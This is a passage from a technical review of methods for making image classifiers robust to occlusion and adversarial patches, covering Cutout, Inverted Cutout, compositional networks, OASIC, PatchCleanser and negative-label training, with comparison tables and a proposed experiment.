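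There is reason to doubt that inversion makes a network more robust, because the inverted network and its ordinary twin compute the same function. Apart from rounding, they have the same adversarial examples and the same pixel gradients, so inversion by itself neither removes adversarial examples nor hides them from a gradient attack. Any added robustness would have to come from the weights that training finds, and ordinary networks trained on unaltered images have almost no accuracy under PGD.

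A transfer attack could easily give a misleading result. The always-inverted network learns different filters from the standard network, so adversarial examples made on one may not work well on the other. A white-box PGD attack would be a better first test. It would need no adaptation, since the inversion is a subtraction with a constant gradient.

Milošević and Racković describe their approach as much simpler than training on adversarial examples. It is simpler, but its better accuracy on cut digits doesn't make it a substitute for adversarial training.

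### CIFAR-10 and combined networks

The same researchers used CIFAR-10 photographs in 2021. They also began describing missing features as low-impact ones, which describes the calculation better, because a feature with a response of 0.1 is weak but not missing. They found that validation accuracy generally rose but the networks also lost some important knowledge, and they proposed a way to overcome this.

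An inverted network can be more accurate than an ordinary one and still fail on images that the ordinary one classifies correctly. Suppose the ordinary network classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and the inverted one fails on 40 of those but gets 50 of the others right, for a total of 710. A system that always chose the right network for each image would classify 750 correctly. Averaging the two networks' probabilities might achieve part of that gain.

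In 2019, Milošević and Racković suggested combining traditional classification with classification by absent features, after initial tests that they called promising. *Extensions and Detailed Analysis of Synergy Between Traditional Classification and Classification Based ...* (Racković, Vidaković and Milošević, 2025) returns to this combination.

A system that combines an ordinary network with an inverted one should be compared with two ordinary networks that have had the same total amount of training. Two ordinary networks with different random starts also make partly different mistakes, and averaging their outputs often improves accuracy. Every inverted network is equivalent to an ordinary one, so the combined system is equivalent to a pair of ordinary networks trained in different ways. Higher accuracy from the combined system would therefore not be enough to show that missing features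 contribute anything special.

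## How other methods handle hidden objects, and how negative training compares

The most consistent missing-feature network gained an average of 3.2 points on cut digits, but it was compared only with a network trained without cut images. A network trained on masked images, or one designed to find the occluder and ignore it, would be a stronger baseline. On photographs of vehicles, such methods have raised average accuracy by 10 points or more, and by over 20 when most of the vehicle is hidden.

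### Training on masked images

The simplest method is to hide parts of the training images and keep their labels. Cutout erases squares at random positions. Hide-and-Seek divides an image into a grid and erases each cell with a fixed probability. When a cat's face is erased, a network that usually recognises cats by their faces has to recognise the cat by its body.

In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, Fong and Vedaldi (2019) tested two ways of training with masked images on ImageNet. Masking a random share of the images did not help. When each batch contained a whole and a masked copy of every image, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.40% to 77.25% at best. But they tested only on whole images, so these figures don't measure how well the network classifies hidden objects.

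In *Occlusion-Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks via Inverted Cutout*, Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler reversed Cutout by keeping one square of each training image and erasing the rest. The square was 16 to 128 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image, so it covered at most a third of the picture. They argue that a network trained on nearly whole images can come to depend on combinations of distant parts, such as both ends of a car, and that a real occluder often hides one of them. Showing only a small square makes the network learn what each part indicates by itself. The method is less suitable for small objects, which may lie entirely outside the square.

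The table shows accuracy on photographs in which other objects naturally hide part of a vehicle. The training photographs showed unobstructed vehicles. All four networks are based on VGG-16, an older convolutional design.

| Network | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 88.7% | 78.8% | 63.0% |
| Cutout | 99.3% | 90.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% |
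| Part-based network | 99.4% | 95.3% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Inverted Cutout | 99.5% | 94.5% | 90.8% | 89.4% |

The last column covers only 73 images, so the three-point difference between the bottom two rows could easily be chance. Both rows are more than 20 points above ordinary training, which is much too large a difference to be chance.

### Networks with a model of the occluder

The part-based network in the table comes from Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. It replaces the final layers of an ordinary network with a model of where an object's parts should be:

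1. Group the feature vectors from all positions in the training images into clusters. Each cluster tends to correspond to a recurring part, such as a tyre.
2. For each class, learn how likely each part is at each position, with separate models for different viewpoints.
3. Learn an occluder model from photographs that contain none of the objects. It records how likely each part is anywhere in such a picture.
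4. In a new image, use whichever model explains each position better.

On a logarithmic scale, the score of class y is

s_y = Σ_p max(E_p,y , O_p)

where E is the log-likelihood of the features at position p under the class's model and O is their log-likelihood under the occluder model.

Suppose a leaf covers the loop of a 9. At the loop's position, the features have a log-likelihood of −8 under the model for 9, −5 under the model for 1 and −3 under the occluder model. At the stem's position, the figures are −1, −2 and −6. Without the occluder model, 9 scores −9 and 1 scores −7, so the network chooses 1. With it, both classes get −3 for the loop's position, so 9 scores −4 and 1 scores −5, and the network chooses 9. The hidden loop doesn't count against 9, whereas it would in an ordinary or an inverted network.

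Training needs only class labels, not marks showing where the occluders are. The design is weak at separating classes that differ in small details. *Robustness Out of the Box* (Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) tested it on German traffic signs, where speed limits differ only in their digits. The design reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary VGG-16. Adjusting its features to distinguish similar signs raised its accuracy to 75.9%.

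### Painting over the occluder

Grey patches distract a network less than foliage or rubble does, so Gijzen and colleagues turn every occluder into a grey patch. Their system, OASIC, works in four steps:

1. Compare each region of the test image with clean reference photographs of cars, and give it an anomaly score that is high if it looks like nothing in them.
2. Choose a threshold from the distribution of scores in that image, and paint everything above it grey.
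3. Average the scores over the whole image to estimate how much is hidden.
4. Pick a classifier from a pool of eleven. Each has trained on cars with random grey patches up to a certain coverage (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), and the system picks the one whose maximum is closest to the estimate.

The pool is useful because no single classifier was best at every severity. Gijzen and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against severity. OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a classifier trained in the standard way on images occluded by vegetation, and 23.7 points higher than one trained on clean images. The 18.5-point gain combines changes to the training occluders, the masking and the choice of classifier. Versions with only the masking or only the choice of classifier did worse than the full system, so both parts contribute.

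The occluder is hard to find when little of the car is visible. With 20% of the image covered, an occluded pixel had a higher anomaly score than a visible one about 95% of the time. With 80% covered, this fell to between 58% and 76%, depending on the occluder. Guessing would give 50%. All the occluders were cut-outs pasted onto photographs, so the system still needs to be tested on natural occlusion.

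### Which layers matter

*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* measures robustness as average accuracy over all levels of occlusion, divided by accuracy on clean images. A transformer and a convolutional network of similar size both had 34.8% accuracy on clean images. When a solid edge slid across the picture, they kept an average of 74.8% and 72.2% of that accuracy. Under simulated snow, the transformer kept 60.0% and the convolutional network 38.2%. The researchers argue that flakes corrupt the small neighbourhoods that a convolutional network's early layers depend on, while a transformer combines information from the whole image from the start.

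They also retrained only the final layer of a CLIP model on vehicle photographs without simulated occlusion. Clean accuracy rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, but with snow covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 43.1%, below the untouched model's 49.1%. Retraining every layer avoided this. The fully retrained model has a lower robustness score under snow than the untouched one (44.5% compared with 54.0%), but only because the score divides by clean accuracy. Multiplying each score by the model's clean accuracy gives an average accuracy under snow of about 42% for the fully retrained model and 30% for the untouched one.

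The researchers conclude that robustness to occlusion arises mainly in the early and middle layers, which would leave negative methods that change only the final layers little chance of improving it. But the final layers can evidently learn to cope with occlusion if they see it in training. When Körschens and colleagues froze every layer of VGG-16 and trained only new layers on top, Inverted Cutout still raised average accuracy on artificial occlusions from 78.4% to 93.2%. The CLIP results are also less certain because the dataset had only about 50 images per class and the researchers ran each test once.

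### Competition between units

*Competition improves robustness against loss of information* (Kermani Kolankeh, Teichmann and Hamker, 2015) provides some evidence that suppressing rivals helps with occlusion. The researchers compared four single-layer models of early vision. They shrank MNIST digits to 12 × 12 pixels, trained each model on whole digits and passed its 288 outputs to a linear classifier. They then tested each model on digits with 5% to 60% of their own pixels deleted at random.

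The two most robust models had the strongest competition between units. In one, units that are often active together learn to inhibit each other, so the best-matching unit silences similar ones. In the other, called predictive coding, units compete for the input. The model reconstructs the image from its active units and divides each input value by its reconstruction. An input of 1 becomes 0.5 if its reconstruction is 2, so it supports every unit less, and becomes 2 if its reconstruction is 0.5. After 200 rounds, mainly the units that best explain the image are still active. Unlike channel suppression, neither model has to predict the class first.

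When Kermani Kolankeh and colleagues switched the competition off and retrained the classifier, it was less accurate on occluded digits than a classifier using the raw image. The drop probably overstates the value of competition, because the units had learned their weights with competition on. A model trained without competition from the start did about as well as the raw-image classifier.

This is weak support for negative labels in any case. In the model with direct inhibition, the strongest inhibition was between units that responded to similar digits, mostly of the same class, so the competition removed duplicate responses more than it suppressed wrong classes. Like the cut digits, the test images had no distracting texture.

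### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is an occluder that an attacker designs. The attacker can change the pixels in a small region in any way, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, but can't change the rest of the image.

Cosgrove and colleagues used two black-box attacks on photographs of vehicles and furniture. One learns where to place pieces of texture that tend to produce a particular class. The other searches at random over the position and pixels of a patch. Each attack could cover 10% of the image. The table shows how often they fooled a network on images it had classified correctly.

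| Network | Clean accuracy | One texture patch | Four texture patches | Random search, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 98.8% | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 trained on patches | 96.0% | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Part-based network | 98.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

The part-based network had no adversarial training, yet it resisted patches far better than the adversarially trained network. The latter was trained on a weaker attack than those in the test, because training on the stronger attacks would have taken too much computation.

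Neither attack used gradients, so the part-based network's true robustness could be much lower than measured. An adaptive attacker could look for a patch that a wrong class's model fits better than the occluder model does. On traffic signs, the part-based network's low clean accuracy also offsets some of its advantage. Random search with patches covering 1% of the image left it with about 35% accuracy, compared with about 20% for the network trained on patches.

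### Certifying a prediction with masks

Masks can also prove that no patch of a given size will change a prediction. The defence PatchCleanser uses a set of overlapping masks, arranged so that any allowed patch fits completely inside at least one of them. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, apply it to German traffic signs with 36 masks. It classifies an image as follows:

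1. Classify the image 36 times, covering it with a different mask each time. If all the predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the prediction never changes, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority prediction.

To certify a clean image, the defence checks all 666 ways of covering it with one or two masks. If every prediction is correct, no patch can change the final answer.

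The proof relies on some mask M covering the patch, wherever it is. The attacked image with M applied is identical to the clean image with M applied, so every prediction that involves M is correct. If all the predictions in step 1 agree, they match M's prediction and are correct. If they disagree, a mask with a wrong prediction can't pass step 2, because adding M changes the prediction to the right class. If the majority is wrong, M is in the minority and passes step 2 with the right class. If the majority is right, step 3 returns its class unless step 2 has already done so.

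The proof covers every possible patch of that size, so certified accuracy doesn't depend on how well an attack searches, and gradient masking can't inflate it.

With a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way and patches covering 2.4% of the image, the defence certified only 4.8% of the signs. The masks must be larger than the patch, and a mask over the centre can hide the digits of a speed limit. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, and the defence's accuracy on clean images fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

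The defended network had 85.7% accuracy on images attacked with actual patches. These patches were designed to fool the classifier without its defence, so a better attack could lower accuracy further. On the 2,000 test images, robust accuracy must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. Each network was trained once, and all the patches were digital.

### When training against masks backfires

Training on the most damaging mask for each image can make a network less robust to masks when there are few training images. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, showed this with 500 images from CIFAR-10. Their masks black out a square of 2 × 2 pixels, and they tested the network with the square in every position.

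| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, mask training | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, mask training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 56% | 48% | 36% | 34% |
| ResNet-50 | 55% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| VGG-11 | 60% | 52% | 45% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | 59% | 50% | 40% | 35% |

After mask training, the masks changed fewer predictions, but the networks misclassified so many more clean images that their accuracy under attack still fell. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training lowered accuracy further.

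Clarysse and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier for two classes. One feature determines the class and has a value of r/2 or −r/2. The others are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attack moves the real feature towards the wrong class by ε. If there are fewer images than features, the classifier can also separate the training images by their noise. Its weight on the real feature and its total weight on the noise have the ratio

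(r − 2ε) : 2γ

where γ measures how well noise alone separates the training images. Take r = 12 and γ = 4.5, which is roughly what 50 images with 1,000 features would give. Ordinary training gives a ratio of 12 to 9, and training against an attack with ε = 4 gives 4 to 9. Under that same attack, the first classifier is wrong about 0.4% of the time and the second about 19%. Weakening the only useful feature during training made the classifier rely more on noise.

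Mask training improved robustness when given enough CIFAR-10 images. Saxena and colleagues had 26,640 training images and chose their masks at random, so their success doesn't contradict this result.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a negative-label method with occlusion training on the same data. The closest is part of the Inverted Cutout study, in which Körschens and colleagues trained each network with two different losses, ordinary cross-entropy and one-vs-the-rest. The one-vs-the-rest loss has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so it in effect uses negative labels, although the researchers didn't present it that way.

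The table shows accuracy when artificial occluders hide 60–80% of a vehicle. The convolutional layers were frozen, and the learning rate and number of passes were the same throughout.

| Occluder | Cross-entropy | Separate outputs | Cross-entropy with Inverted Cutout | Separate outputs with Inverted Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White boxes | 61.8% | 66.4% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| Random noise | 56.2% | 60.9% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
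| Textures | 51.9% | 59.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| Other objects | 60.8% | 61.4% | 85.1% | 87.4% |

Separate outputs added between 0.6 and 7.6 points, while Inverted Cutout added between 24 and 35. Separate outputs added 4.6 points with white boxes but only 0.6 with other objects. This pattern doesn't suggest that they worked by suppressing false evidence, which should have helped most with other objects, since those have real features of their own, and least with white boxes.

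Körschens and colleagues retrained all the layers and tested on natural occlusions. Separate outputs raised average accuracy by 0.0 points with one type of final layers and 0.9 with another, while Inverted Cutout raised it by 10.1 and 5.7. The two methods seem to work together, since adding separate outputs to Inverted Cutout raised accuracy by another 1.1 and 1.6 points. But as in adversarial training, the gains from separate outputs may come from the changed push on the true class rather than from the negative training.

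A direct test would train the same network with cross-entropy alone, with an added negative loss, with masked images, and with both. The negative loss could be MART's margin term, computed without an attack, and a fifth network with doubled cross-entropy would serve as a control. Each version would need its own tuned learning rate, several runs, and validation images whose occluders don't appear in the final test. The comparison would be worth running on both 500 images and the full dataset, because masking may be less effective relative to the negative loss when data are scarce.

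The final test should cover objects with grey patches, textures and natural occluders, and could also count how many images PatchCleanser certifies. If the negative loss helped only when the training images were whole, masking would provide the same benefit. If it improved a model trained with masking by several points on images occluded by textures, but not on those occluded by grey patches, it would probably be suppressing false evidence as intended.
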